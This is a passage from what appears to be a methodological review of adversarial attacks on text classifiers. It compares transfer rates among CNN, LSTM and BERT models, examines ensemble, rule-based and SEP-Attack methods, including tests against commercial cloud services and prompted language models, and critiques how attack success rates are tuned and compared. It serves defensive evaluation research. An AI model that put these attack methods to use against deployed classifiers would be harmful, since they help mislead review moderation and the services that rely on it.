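| Source | Target | Accuracy on altered reviews | Clean accuracy | Estimated transfer |
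|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | WordLSTM | 84.9% | 89.8% | 5.5% |
| WordCNN | BERT | 90.2% | 90.9% | 0.8% |
| WordLSTM | WordCNN | 74.9% | 89.2% | 16.0% |
| WordLSTM | BERT | 87.9% | 90.9% | 3.3% |
| BERT | WordCNN | 84.1% | 89.2% | 5.7% |
| BERT | WordLSTM | 85.1% | 89.8% | 5.2% |

BERT mislabels 9.8% of the adversarial reviews built on the WordCNN, but it also mislabels 9.1% of ordinary reviews, so it could have made nearly all of those errors without the attack. The estimated transfer rate of 0.8% may be too low, since BERT is probably more accurate than usual on reviews that the WordCNN also got right. If BERT had labelled 95% of the originals correctly, the transfer rate would be about 5%. The paper does not report BERT's accuracy on those originals, which is needed to settle the question.

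Weak transfer is to be expected because TextFooler stops as soon as the source classifier's prediction flips, so many altered reviews lie only just across that classifier's decision boundary. A target with a slightly different boundary will still classify those reviews correctly.

In Jin and colleagues' IMDB tests, adversarial reviews built on the WordLSTM fooled the WordCNN far more often than those built on BERT did, and reviews built on BERT and on the WordCNN fooled the WordLSTM about equally often. These results do not support their conclusion that adversarial texts transfer better when built on the more accurate model, BERT. BERT was the better source in only one of four comparisons, on SNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another.

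### When the target often makes mistakes

Ordinary errors matter even more when a classifier predicts one to five stars, because neighbouring ratings are easy to confuse. In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) attacked two such classifiers, BERT and a network with self-attention. Their attack adds a sentence to the start of a review without changing the review's own words. When it added a garbled sentence about chickens walking around to a complaint that ends "this place is awful!!!", the predicted rating went from the lowest to the highest.

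In the transfer test, BERT predicted the wrong rating for 68.6% of altered reviews. It already got 29.7% of unaltered reviews wrong, and correcting for this reduces the rate to about 55%. With TextFooler, which could edit only the added sentence, the error rate was 31.8%, only about two points above BERT's usual rate.

Wang and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives five stars to a review below three stars, or one star to a review above three. This measure needs less correction because an ordinary mistake is unlikely to be that large. On this measure, T3's transfer rate against BERT was 49.9% and TextFooler's was 4.2%.

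### Which classifiers share weaknesses

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers on MR and another 63 on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The classifiers differed in four ways:

- architecture: LSTM, bidirectional LSTM, CNN or BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT
- tokenisation: whole words, single characters, both, or the word pieces that BERT uses
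- word vectors: random at the start of training or taken from a published set
- capacity: the number of layers

The researchers attacked each classifier with PWWS, which replaces words one at a time, and with a genetic attack. They then tested 500 of the successful alterations on the other classifiers.

Some targets are easy to fool whatever the source, so Yuan and colleagues also measured a base rate for each one. They trained a second copy of the target from a different random start and measured how often adversarial texts built on the copy fooled the original. Suppose the base rate is 90% for target A and 60% for target B, and texts built on a third classifier fool A 70% of the time and B 50%. The third classifier has more in common with B, because the success rate of its texts is 10 points below the base rate for B and 20 points below it for A. Both the success rate and the base rate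 include the target's ordinary errors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of them.

The table shows the average gap from the base rate on MR when the source and target differ in one respect.

| Difference between source and target | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Architecture | 14.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Word vectors | 11.4 points | 1.5 points |
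| Number of layers | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |

The order was the same on AG News. An attacker using PWWS gains much more from a source with the right tokenisation than from one that matches the target's depth. For the genetic attack, almost any source did nearly as well as a retrained copy of the target. Some of the 28.5 points may reflect pretraining rather than tokenisation, because the classifiers that read both words and characters also used pretrained ELMo vectors.

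Adversarial texts often transfer much better in one direction between two classifiers than in the other. On AG News, PWWS texts built on LSTMs fooled the BERT family 19.0% of the time, while texts built on the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words affects them less. Texts seldom transferred in either direction between character-based classifiers and the others.

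### Attacking several source models at once

An alteration that fools several different classifiers is more likely to fool another. Yuan and colleagues therefore attacked ensembles, which average the outputs of their members, and used a genetic algorithm to choose the members. It scores a set of models S by

f(S) = average over targets t of max over s in S of min over a of r(s, t, a)

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of texts built on model s with attack a that fool target t. For each target, the formula scores every source in the set by the success rate of the attack that transfers worst from it, then takes the highest score. The algorithm keeps high-scoring sets, mixes their members, and occasionally swaps in a new model.

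The resulting ensembles usually transferred better than those a senior researcher had picked by hand, especially when the ensembles were small. Some beat the base rate, meaning they fooled targets more often than retrained copies of those targets did. The gains were small beyond six members. The six chosen for PWWS on MR included word-based, character-based and mixed models as well as RoBERTa, which fits the finding about tokenisation. However, the search used transfer rates to the same models on which Yuan and colleagues then tested the ensembles, which may have inflated the results.

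They also turned one six-member ensemble into a list of replacement rules. For each word in the training texts, they tried every synonym and recorded how far, on average, it moved the ensemble towards the wrong label. An attacker can then apply the highest-scoring rules to any review without running a classifier. These are the success rates on MR when an attack could change up to 30% of the words.

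| Target | Ensemble rules | Rules from word counts | PWWS, direct | Genetic attack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 63 | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| CNN | 89.1% | 84.3% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

The direct attacks used about 100 to 130 queries per sentence on average, and the rules used none. Against BERT, attacking without queries lowered the success rate by 20 to 35 points.

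The rules from word counts help explain why attacks transfer. Yuan and colleagues made them without a neural network, by measuring how strongly each word is associated with positive or negative labels in the training data. In MR, "toilet" is associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones. This is an accident of the dataset, but every classifier trained on MR can learn the association, so changing "toilet" to "bathroom" may help fool all of them. A commercial service trained on other reviews would not have learned the same accidents, so these rates probably overstate how well the rules would work against it.

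Some rules also change the sentiment. One replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes the review less favourable.

### Triggers that transfer in one direction

Song and colleagues tested whether their universal triggers, fixed phrases placed before every review, work on a second classifier. They report how much accuracy fell for each class, and the table shows these drops as net success rates.

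| Trigger built on | Target | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | 15.0% | 56.2% |
| BERT, SST-2 | LSTM, SST-2 | 46.4% | 30.7% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB | 32.1% | 20.2% |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | 37.8% | 36.4% |

Triggers built on the LSTM fooled BERT about 36% of the time, averaged over both classes. They flipped 56% of negative reviews, the rate that matters for a seller hiding complaints, but only 15% of positive reviews, the rate that matters for a competitor attacking praise. Triggers built on BERT flipped positive reviews more easily than negative ones. Each figure depends on one trigger phrase, so another search could give quite different gaps between the classes.

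The last two rows show that an attack can transfer between classifiers trained on different data. The LSTM for IMDB was trained on whole reviews instead of single sentences, yet a short phrase built on SST-2 flipped between a fifth and a third of its correct predictions.

### Gibberish can transfer best

A high transfer rate may also mean that the attack has destroyed the review. In their study of the grey-box generator, Xu and colleagues tuned four attacks to similar success rates on an LSTM, then tested the resulting texts on a BERT classifier with 97.0% clean accuracy. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies at the strongest setting.

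| Attack | Success on the LSTM | Success on BERT | BLEU (overlap with the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYC | 32.3% | 29.2% | 30.1 |
| HotFlip | 35.4% | 6.0% | 77.7 |
| TextFooler | 35.7% | 5.5% | 85.6 |
| Grey-box generator with copying | 31.3% | 7.1% | 80.2 |

TYC, a white-box attack that moves word vectors and then looks for the nearest real words, kept about nine tenths of its effect on the new target, while the other three attacks kept less than a quarter. But Xu and colleagues describe TYC's output as "largely gibberish". It turned a review praising an organised and professional business into a string that included "smushes gazebos slobbering americanised". Such text no longer has a sentiment for BERT to label correctly.

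Xu and colleagues suggest that attacks that perform worse on their own target may transfer better. Damage to the text seems a simpler explanation for the better transfer. If so, ranking attacks by transfer alone will favor those that leave readers unable to tell what the reviewer thought.

### How SEP-Attack works without querying the target

*SEP-Attack* combines several of these ideas. Its main experiments use five types of classifier: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and TextCNN, a convolutional network. When one is the target, the other four are the source models. The attack has to guess which of them most resembles the target, so it tries several guesses:

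1. It generates random sets of four weights, one weight per source model, and picks four sets that differ as much as possible.
2. With each set, it calculates a confidence score for the review.
3. It ranks the words by deleting each in turn, then replaces them with the synonyms that lower the confidence score most. It continues until the altered text is further from the original than the final limit allows.
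4. It restores original words one at a time, starting with those whose return raises the confidence score least, until the text is back within the limit.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 ten times for each set of weights, which gives 40 candidates, and selects ten to try on the target.

The confidence score is

δ = Σ wₙ × (score for the true label − score for the wrong label)

where wₙ is the weight of source model n. Suppose the four models give the true label scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The differences are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and with equal weights of a quarter the confidence score is 0.35. The last model is already wrong, but the attack keeps lowering the total. Unlike TextFooler, it does not stop when a label flips, which should leave its candidates further past the boundary.

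Step 5 favours candidates that still work after small changes. The attack swaps a few of the altered words for other close synonyms and averages the resulting confidence scores. If the average stays low, the candidate probably does not depend on a quirk of the source models. This step appears to add little. Against BERT on Yelp, the success rate was 92.7% without it and 93.0% with it. One table gives 99.1% for the full attack, but this looks like a copying error because the paper reports that figure for IMDB elsewhere. Choosing diverse weights instead of random ones helped more, raising the rate from 89.7%.

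### SEP-Attack's results on sentiment

The paper counts a success if any of the ten candidates fools the target, and includes only reviews that the target labelled correctly before the attack. The table compares SEP-Attack with Yuan and colleagues' rules, a version of TextFooler that attacks an ensemble, and TextFooler run directly on the target with a limit of 100 queries.

| Test set | Target | SEP-Attack | Rules | TextFooler on an ensemble | TextFooler, direct |
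|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BERT | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 47.1% |
| MR | LSTM | 78.5% | 49.5% | 26.2% | 76.1% |
| MR | TextCNN | 75.9% | 45.6% | 22.2% | 64.6% |
| Yelp | BERT | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 14.8% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 93.6% | 52.8% | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Yelp | TextCNN | 82.9% | 52.7% | 27.0% | 22.5% |
| IMDB | BERT | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 7.1% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 99.5% | 65.7% | 46.5% | 7.4% |
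| IMDB | TextCNN | 98.8% | 57.7% | 53.0% | 10.2% |

Near-perfect success on IMDB without queries during the attack is remarkable, but the comparison with direct TextFooler is weak evidence about transfer, because the limit of 100 queries usually stops TextFooler on IMDB before it has finished ranking the words. Without such a limit, TextFooler flipped nearly all of BERT's correct labels in Enhos and colleagues' tests.

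Allowing ten attempts also raises the measured success rate. If each candidate had an independent 23% chance of fooling the target, at least one of ten would succeed 93% of the time. Candidates for the same review resemble each other, so the true rate for a single submission is probably well above 23%, but it must be lower than the published figures.

The MR results are also questionable because TextCNN's clean accuracy there was 94.6%, compared with 78.0% for the similar WordCNN that Jin and colleagues attacked. Such a large gap suggests that some test sentences may have been in the training data.

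On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack also succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% against Google Cloud, both commercial services. The best direct attacks, with 100 queries each, reached 59.8% and 37.1%. These percentages are consistent with Alibaba having labelled about 92 of the reviews correctly and Google about 97. SEP-Attack's lead on Alibaba is therefore about four reviews and could be chance, but its lead on Google is far too large to be chance.

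The tests on prompted language models used three older models. On Yelp, SEP-Attack's success rate was 65.0% against Llama 3 8B, 72.9% against Mistral 7B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. The other two transfer attacks were also allowed ten attempts, but their success rates were only 9% to 22%, so random variation in the models' answers probably explains little of SEP-Attack's success.

The paper measures the attack's success but not whether readers still see the original sentiment, and its examples give some reason to doubt that they do. In a favourable IMDB review, the attack changed "good performances" to "adequate performances" and "engaging" to "implicate". The first change weakens the praise, and the second makes the sentence hard to follow.

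### What a transfer rate tells a defender

A direct success rate assumes the attacker has access to the target, while a transfer rate indicates what remains possible if the company hides its classifier's scores and blocks accounts that submit many versions of one review. In Xu and colleagues' test, TextFooler succeeded 35.7% of the time on the LSTM it could query and 5.5% of the time on the BERT classifier it could not, so restricting queries might stop most such attacks. The same restriction would help much less against SEP-Attack unless it also kept the attacker from making ten attempts.

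Gu and colleagues describe a measure for this comparison on a single target. It is the change in the target's output caused by an attack built on the source, divided by the change caused by an attack built on the target itself. A ratio near one means that keeping the target secret offers little protection.

A low transfer rate is weaker evidence of safety than a low direct rate, because the attacker may have chosen a poor source model. TextBugger's reviews fooled Google's service at most 27.4% of the time on IMDB, while SEP-Attack's later fooled it 75.3% of the time on Yelp. The two tests used different reviews, different numbers of attempts and probably different versions of the service, but a company that relied on the first figure would have been too confident. It is safer to test several source models, including one with the target's tokenisation, and to plan for the highest rate.

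Transfer tests can also show whether replacing a classifier would stop reviews that already fool it. The company can build adversarial reviews on the old version and try them on the new one. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that more of these reviews would still fool the new classifier if the company retrained the same design than if it switched to a different tokenisation. On MR, a different tokenisation reduced PWWS's transfer by a further 28.5 points on average.

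## Comparing attacks that were tuned on different classifiers

An attack tuned on one classifier often does much worse on another. Researchers still rank attacks by success rates measured on different classifiers, probably because copying a published rate is much less work than rerunning the attack. The gap between two copied rates depends on the classifiers, the reviews, the constraints and how much each attack was tuned, as well as on the attacks themselves.

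### TextFooler's ranking on IMDB

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they compared it with two earlier attacks on IMDB. They reported success rates of 86.7% for TextBugger, 97.0% for a genetic attack and 99.7% for TextFooler. They wrote that the comparison used "the same target model and dataset", and the model was an LSTM.

In fact there were three LSTMs. The TextBugger figures, including the 6.9% of words changed, exactly match those from Li and colleagues' white-box test on an LSTM they trained themselves. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, who also trained their own LSTM, reported the 97.0% in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018).

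| | TextBugger | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86.7% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Words changed | 6.9% | 14.7% | 5.1% |
| Target's clean accuracy | 90.7% | 90% | 89.8% |
| Access | Gradients and scores | Scores | Scores |
| Permitted changes | Misspellings and nearby words | Near-synonyms | Near-synonyms |
| Main limits | Similarity to the original above 0.8 | 20% of the words, 20 rounds of search | Similarity of each word and of the whole text |

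The three networks have almost the same clean accuracy, but they may still differ widely in how easily an attack can fool them. On IMDB, for example, BERT was only about one percentage point more accurate than Jin and colleagues' LSTM but was far harder to attack.

The reviews also differed in length. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly labelled reviews limited to 100 words each, while TextFooler worked on whole reviews with an average of 215 words. The 20% limit therefore allowed the genetic attack to change at most 20 words, but would allow 43 in a 215-word review. The difference in length also makes the gap in words changed look larger as a percentage than as a count. The genetic attack changed 14.7% of words, which is at most about 15 per review, and TextFooler changed 5.1%, which is about 11.

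Jin and colleagues' comparison on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, has the same problem. They list success rates of 70.0% for the genetic attack and 95.8% for TextFooler, both with InferSent as the target, but Alzantot and colleagues had attacked a simpler network that adds up the word vectors in each sentence.

TextFooler may still be the strongest of the three attacks. Its 2.7-point lead over the genetic attack on IMDB is too large to be sampling error, but a more vulnerable LSTM, longer texts or looser constraints could each explain it.

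### One attack, several success rates

Later reruns show how much such rates can vary. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) reports the genetic attack's results on an LSTM with 83.1% clean accuracy, and *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) reports the same attack's results on BERT. Morris and colleagues reran several attacks when they introduced the TextAttack library, and Enhos and colleagues used TextFooler as a baseline for their own attack. The table also includes Morris and colleagues' study of constraints and Xu and colleagues' evaluation of six attacks.

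| Attack, target and test set | Success rate | Words changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 14.7% | Alzantot and colleagues |
| | 98.7% | not given | *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* |
| | 73.0% | 4.0% | Morris and colleagues, TextAttack |
| Genetic, BERT, MR | 68.3% | 14.5% | *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* |
| | 40.7% | 19.1% | Morris and colleagues, TextAttack |
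| TextFooler, BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 6.1% | Jin and colleagues |
| | 99.0% | 14.1% | Enhos and colleagues |
| | 100.0% | 7.2% | Morris and colleagues, TextAttack |
| TextFooler, BERT, MR | 86.6% | 16.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| | 88.7% | 18.7% | Morris and colleagues, TextAttack |
| | 91.1% | 18.9% | Morris and colleagues, constraint study |
| TextFooler, CNN, Yelp | 98.8% | 8.3% | Jin and colleagues |
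| | about 8% | at most 7 words | Xu and colleagues |

The genetic attack's success rate on an LSTM varies by 26 percentage points, nearly ten times TextFooler's lead in the original ranking. In *SEP-Attack*, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB fell as low as 7.1% with a limit of 100 queries.

Some of these differences have a known cause. TextAttack contains a faster version of the genetic attack that checks more strictly whether each new word fits its context, so Morris and colleagues expected it to succeed less often. They also explain why BAE, which takes its replacements from a language model, had a 73.2% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB in its developers' tests but 88.8% in TextAttack's version. The developers' LSTM used word vectors that place synonyms close together, so swapping one synonym for another changed its input less than it did for TextAttack's LSTM, which used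 ordinary vectors.

TextFooler's rise from 85.0% to 99.0% against BERT on IMDB is harder to explain. Enhos and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT on only 1,000 reviews, compared with the 25,000 in IMDB's training set, which could have made the model easier to fool. But with their defence added, BERT labelled 91.9% of unaltered reviews correctly, so the small training set seems to have reduced its accuracy only slightly.

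A different implementation of the attack is a more likely cause. The table below compares three attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Developers' figure | TextAttack's version | Enhos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Particle swarm | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BAE | 45.9% | 55.6% | 55.3% |

Enhos and colleagues' rates are all within one percentage point of TextAttack's, even though the two sets of rates came from different trained versions of BERT. Their listed settings for BAE and BERT-Attack also match TextAttack's, so they probably ran its versions of the attacks. For TextFooler, they list a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which is looser than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues report. In the study of constraints, this threshold affected the success rate more than any other.

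TextFooler changed 14.1% of the words in Enhos and colleagues' test, which the looser threshold does not explain. In a 215-word review, that would be about 30 words. If the test used short passages, that would explain both this figure and the surprisingly low query count. Jin and colleagues' attack changed 16.7% of the words in MR's single sentences. Enhos and colleagues' own attack splits reviews into sentences or smaller chunks, and they may have given the other attacks similar pieces.

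The two figures for MR in the study of constraints also seem to come from different implementations. The 86.6% agrees with Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, as do the study's figures for IMDB and Yelp. The 91.1% comes from a TextAttack run that used fewer than half as many queries. The study's main result is a fall of 76.0 points, from 86.6% for the original attack to 10.6% for the tightened one, which was built in TextAttack. Starting from 91.1% would make the fall 80.5 points, which slightly strengthens the conclusion about constraints.

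The Yelp results are the furthest apart. Xu and colleagues' limit of seven changed words is an unlikely cause, since the attack succeeded much more often against their two LSTMs under the same limit. Seven words are also about 21% of an average review in their test set, whereas Jin and colleagues' attack needed to change only 8.3% of the words to fool their own CNN almost every time. The cause may be how Xu and colleagues trained their CNN, or an error in running the attack on it. The later grey-box study by Xu and colleagues again reports an accuracy of 87.7% for the CNN under TextFooler, but this and many of the other figures are identical to those in the earlier evaluation, so it does not look like a new test.

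### Comparing search methods under equal constraints

A new attack usually differs from earlier ones in several ways. TextFooler differs from the genetic attack in both how it searches for replacements and which replacements it accepts, so even testing them on the same classifier would not show which of these caused a difference in success rates.

Alzantot and colleagues' search works as follows:

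1. It makes 60 copies of the review and replaces one word in each. For each replacement, it takes the eight nearest synonyms, keeps the four that best fit the context, and picks the one that most increases the score for the wrong label.
2. If the most successful copy now gets the wrong label, the search stops.
3. Otherwise it keeps that copy and creates 59 new ones. Each combines two existing copies, choosing every word at random from one or the other, and then receives one more replacement. Copies with a higher score for the wrong label are more likely to be chosen as parents.
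4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 20 rounds.

Unlike TextFooler's greedy search, the genetic search can undo a replacement, because a new copy may inherit the original word from a parent that still has it.

To compare the two searches fairly, Morris and colleagues put both under the same constraints and ran them on BERT with 1,000 MR sentences.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
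|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Tightened | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Tightened | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search had a higher success rate under both sets of constraints, but it used more than 40 times as many queries in one case and more than 160 times as many in the other. Its 3.9-point lead is probably real. Its 1.4-point lead is within the margin of error for independent samples, which is about 3 points, so only a paired test could show whether that lead is more than chance.

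Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's higher published rate came from looser constraints. Their experiment is good evidence that a better search did not cause the difference. It doesn't establish that the constraints did, because the published rates were also measured on different LSTMs and on reviews of different lengths.

TextFooler was more lenient than the genetic attack in allowing more distant synonyms, but stricter in checking the similarity of the whole text, which the genetic attack did not do. Judges rated TextFooler's alterations higher for preserving meaning, at 3.28 out of 5 compared with 2.70, but a grammar checker found new errors in 50% of them, compared with 32% for the genetic attack.

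Even stating the constraints in common terms is difficult. Alzantot and colleagues limit the distance d between the vectors of the old and new words, while TextFooler sets a minimum cosine similarity. For vectors of length one, the two are related by

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A maximum distance of 0.5 is therefore the same as a minimum similarity of 0.875. Morris and colleagues give the genetic attack's threshold as 0.75, which is the minimum similarity if 0.5 limits the squared distance, as it does in TextAttack. Someone who copied the setting without checking whether the limit applies to the distance or its square would allow more distant synonyms than Alzantot and colleagues describe.

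How effective a search method looks also depends on what it is compared with. In Alzantot and colleagues' test, the genetic search succeeded 97% of the time and a simpler search 52%, with the same target classifier and constraints. That 45-point gain is much larger than the genetic search's 3.9-point gain over TextFooler's search. However, the simpler search chose words at random, favoring those with many synonyms, while TextFooler's starts with the words that most affect the classifier's prediction.

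### How tuning favours the new attack

Most attacks have settings that a researcher must choose, such as how many synonyms to consider or how many altered copies to keep, and the best values depend on the target classifier. If researchers try many values for their own attack but run competing attacks with the published settings, their attack gains an advantage unrelated to its design. The published settings may have been ideal for the classifiers used in the original tests but may work poorly on the new target.

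Attacks that learn from earlier successes adapt to a target even more closely. Enhos and colleagues found that the best replacement for a word differed between BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent one. In their main test, using word lists from a similar model instead of from BERT lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point, but lists from a less similar model might have lowered it more.

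One paper ran the competing attacks with the settings from their original papers, but tuned its own attack on up to 2,000 reviews from the IMDB test set before the evaluation. This tuning changed the attack's position in the ranking.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 100.00% | 104,624 |
| Enhos and colleagues, after 2,000 practice reviews | 99.70% | 27.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.58% | 787 |
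| E2A | 99.36% | 39.3 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 107 |
| Enhos and colleagues, without practice | 98.51% | 29.1 |

Without practice, the attack has a lower success rate than four of its rivals, and after practice only SememePSO has a higher one. The top rates are too close for their order to mean much. On 1,000 reviews, 99.70% and 99.58% differ by about one review. The low query count is a more reliable result, because the attack needed fewer queries than any rival even without practice. E2A, which came closest, also learns in advance which words matter, but from a separate collection of texts.

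Choosing settings on the test reviews can inflate a success rate even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that all have a true success rate of 80%. With 900 reviews, each measured rate has a standard error of 1.3 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the researcher would report about 82%. With 100 reviews, the reported rate would be about 86% on average. Runs on the same reviews tend to give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still favour the attack that was tried with more settings. Choosing the settings on separate development reviews and running only the final choice on the test reviews removes this inflation.

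### Two attacks and two targets

In an invented example, one team tunes its attack A on an LSTM, and another tunes its attack B on BERT. Running both attacks on both classifiers, without changing the attacks' settings, gives these success rates.

| | LSTM | BERT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, tuned on the LSTM | 96% | 74% | 85% |
| Attack B, tuned on BERT | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Average | 93% | 81% | |

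Each team can truthfully report that its attack wins. The first finds that A beats B by 6 points on the LSTM, and the second finds that B beats A by 14 points on BERT. On average, the attack tuned on a given target does 10 points better there than its rival:

½ × [(96 − 90) + (88 − 74)] = 10

A's average success rate over both targets is 4 points lower than B's, even though its headline figure is 8 points higher (96% against 88%). A's headline figure is higher because it was measured on the LSTM, which is 12 points easier to attack on average, and −4 + 12 = 8. Both headline figures include the benefit of tuning, so it cancels out of this comparison.

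The average does not show which attack is better designed either, since A may do badly on BERT only because nobody tuned it there. Suppose a third team tunes both attacks on both targets with equal effort. A's success rate rises from 74% to 85% on BERT, and B's rises from 90% to 97% on the LSTM. B now leads by 3 points on BERT and 1 point on the LSTM, although the 1-point lead could be due to chance.

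If A had instead kept a clear lead on the LSTM after equal tuning, the explanation would be that its method suits that type of network. No attack would then be best overall, and a defender would need to check the result for the classifier they plan to use.

### Filling in the whole table

Morris and colleagues' comparison of published and rerun results covers five attacks, two types of target and three sentiment test sets, or 30 combinations. The original papers gave success rates for only 13 of these. Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to rerun those 13 and to run the other 17. The table shows their results on MR and IMDB.

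| Attack | LSTM, MR | BERT, MR | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Particle swarm | 94.9% | 92.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 86.3% | 78.2% | 97.6% | 80.9% |
| BAE | 74.4% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 55.6% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 64.6% | 40.7% | 73.0% | 46.7% |

On MR, TextFooler does better than the particle-swarm attack against the LSTM but worse against BERT. Each run used 1,000 sentences, and both differences are larger than the usual margin of error. A paper that tested only the LSTM would therefore have confidently ranked the two attacks in the opposite order from a paper that tested only BERT.

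The other three attacks keep the same order on both targets and both test sets. When attacks are 10 or 20 points apart, their order may therefore carry over to a similar classifier, but a lead of 3 points can easily reverse. The order also depends on the constraints and source of replacement words, which TextAttack set separately for each attack. The particle-swarm attack, for example, could choose from three combined sets of synonyms, more than its developers had used on any one test set.

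Even with a complete table, researchers must decide how to combine the results. A plain average gives an outdated LSTM as much weight as the classifier a company runs, and including several similar target classifiers gives their type of network extra weight. Publishing the whole table lets readers choose the rows and columns that fit their situation.

### Equal tuning and unfamiliar targets

A researcher can reduce tuning bias by trying the same number of settings for every attack on the same data, such as 20 combinations on the same 200 development reviews. The constraints have to stay fixed during this search. If similarity thresholds were also tuned for success, most would end up looser. Alzantot and colleagues note that raising their 20% limit on changed words would increase the success rate and lower the quality of the text.

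Giving every attack the same number of tuning trials favors attacks with fewer settings. In Xu and colleagues' evaluation, HotFlip and TextFooler each had one adjustable setting, the maximum number of changed words, so seven trials covered every value. TYC had two, the size of its step through the word vectors and the share of words it could change, so seven trials would cover only a small part of the possible combinations. Limiting queries or computing time instead disadvantages slow attacks, which get fewer trials. Reporting the best result after 5, 10 and 20 trials would show which attacks were still improving when tuning stopped.

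Another approach is to tune every attack on some classifiers and test it on a different one. Unlike a transfer test, this gives each attack its normal access to the new target's scores or gradients while it alters each review. The test is fair in the sense that no attack has been tuned on the target. It shows how well an attack works on an unfamiliar target without further tuning, which is what matters if an attacker has little time or if each query costs money. A patient attacker would tune the attack on the target first, so the result may understate the danger.

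The choice of unfamiliar target can also favour one attack. An attack tuned on RoBERTa will transfer to BERT more easily than one tuned on an LSTM, because RoBERTa and BERT are closely related. With four classifiers, a researcher can tune the attacks on three and test them on the fourth, repeating this until each classifier has been the test target once. All the attacks must be tuned on the same three classifiers each time, or differences in tuning could again favour one of them.

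### Matching the success rate and comparing the text

In both of their studies, Xu and colleagues tuned every attack to roughly the same success rate on the same target and then compared the quality of the altered reviews, which is the reverse of the usual comparison. This prevents an attack from ranking higher merely because its settings allow more damage to the text.

The table gives results from the grey-box study by Xu and colleagues for an LSTM trained on short Yelp reviews. The success rates are calculated from the target's accuracies. Similarity is the cosine between sentence vectors, multiplied by 100.

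| Attack | Success, lower level | Similarity | Success, higher level | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.6% | 88.7 | 24.0% | 84.1 |
| Grey-box generator | 9.4% | 83.5 | 20.4% | 74.6 |
| HotFlip | 17.0% | 47.9 | 22.2% | 38.1 |
| TYC | 13.4% | 11.6 | 22.2% | −7.6 |

TextFooler's result at the higher level is convincing because it has both the highest success rate and the highest similarity. The attacks are poorly matched at the lower level, for which Xu and colleagues accepted any target accuracy between about 80% and 90%. Within that range, HotFlip fooled the target nearly twice as often as the grey-box generator, so some of the generator's advantage in similarity could come from being set to attack less strongly. At the higher level, the two success rates are much closer and the generator's similarity is still far higher, so the difference in similarity is probably real.

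Matching also makes speed easier to compare. At the higher level, the grey-box generator took 0.03 seconds per review, HotFlip 0.3, TextFooler 1.0 and TYC 1.2. The generator's figure excludes training time.

Some attacks cannot reach a chosen level, as happened with TextFooler on the CNN. HotFlip can overshoot a level because it must change at least one word. Xu and colleagues wanted a mild setting at which their CNN would still be about 90% accurate, but changing a single word lowered accuracy below that. On MR, changing one word lowered accuracy so much that they set their highest level at 30% accuracy instead of 40%.

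Which attack produces the best text may depend on the success rate at which the attacks are compared. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept success rates low enough for annotators to make sense of the altered reviews. An attack that produces the best text at 24% success may not do so at 95%, where it also has to change the classifier's label on the hardest reviews. Testing each attack at several success rates gives a curve of text quality against success rate. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how often the attacker needs to succeed.

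Which attack produces the best text also depends on how quality is measured. TextFooler was the best of the four attacks by automatic similarity. Crowdworkers, who read the successful alterations from every attack except TYC, also judged TextFooler's the closest to the originals and the most natural, but the grey-box generator's reviews kept their original sentiment most often. Keeping the sentiment arguably matters most for an attack on a sentiment classifier, but that result is based on 50 altered reviews per attack at each level, so a small lead could be chance.

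Sometimes matching is unnecessary. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* compares its own attack, TAMPERS, with the particle-swarm attack on BERT.

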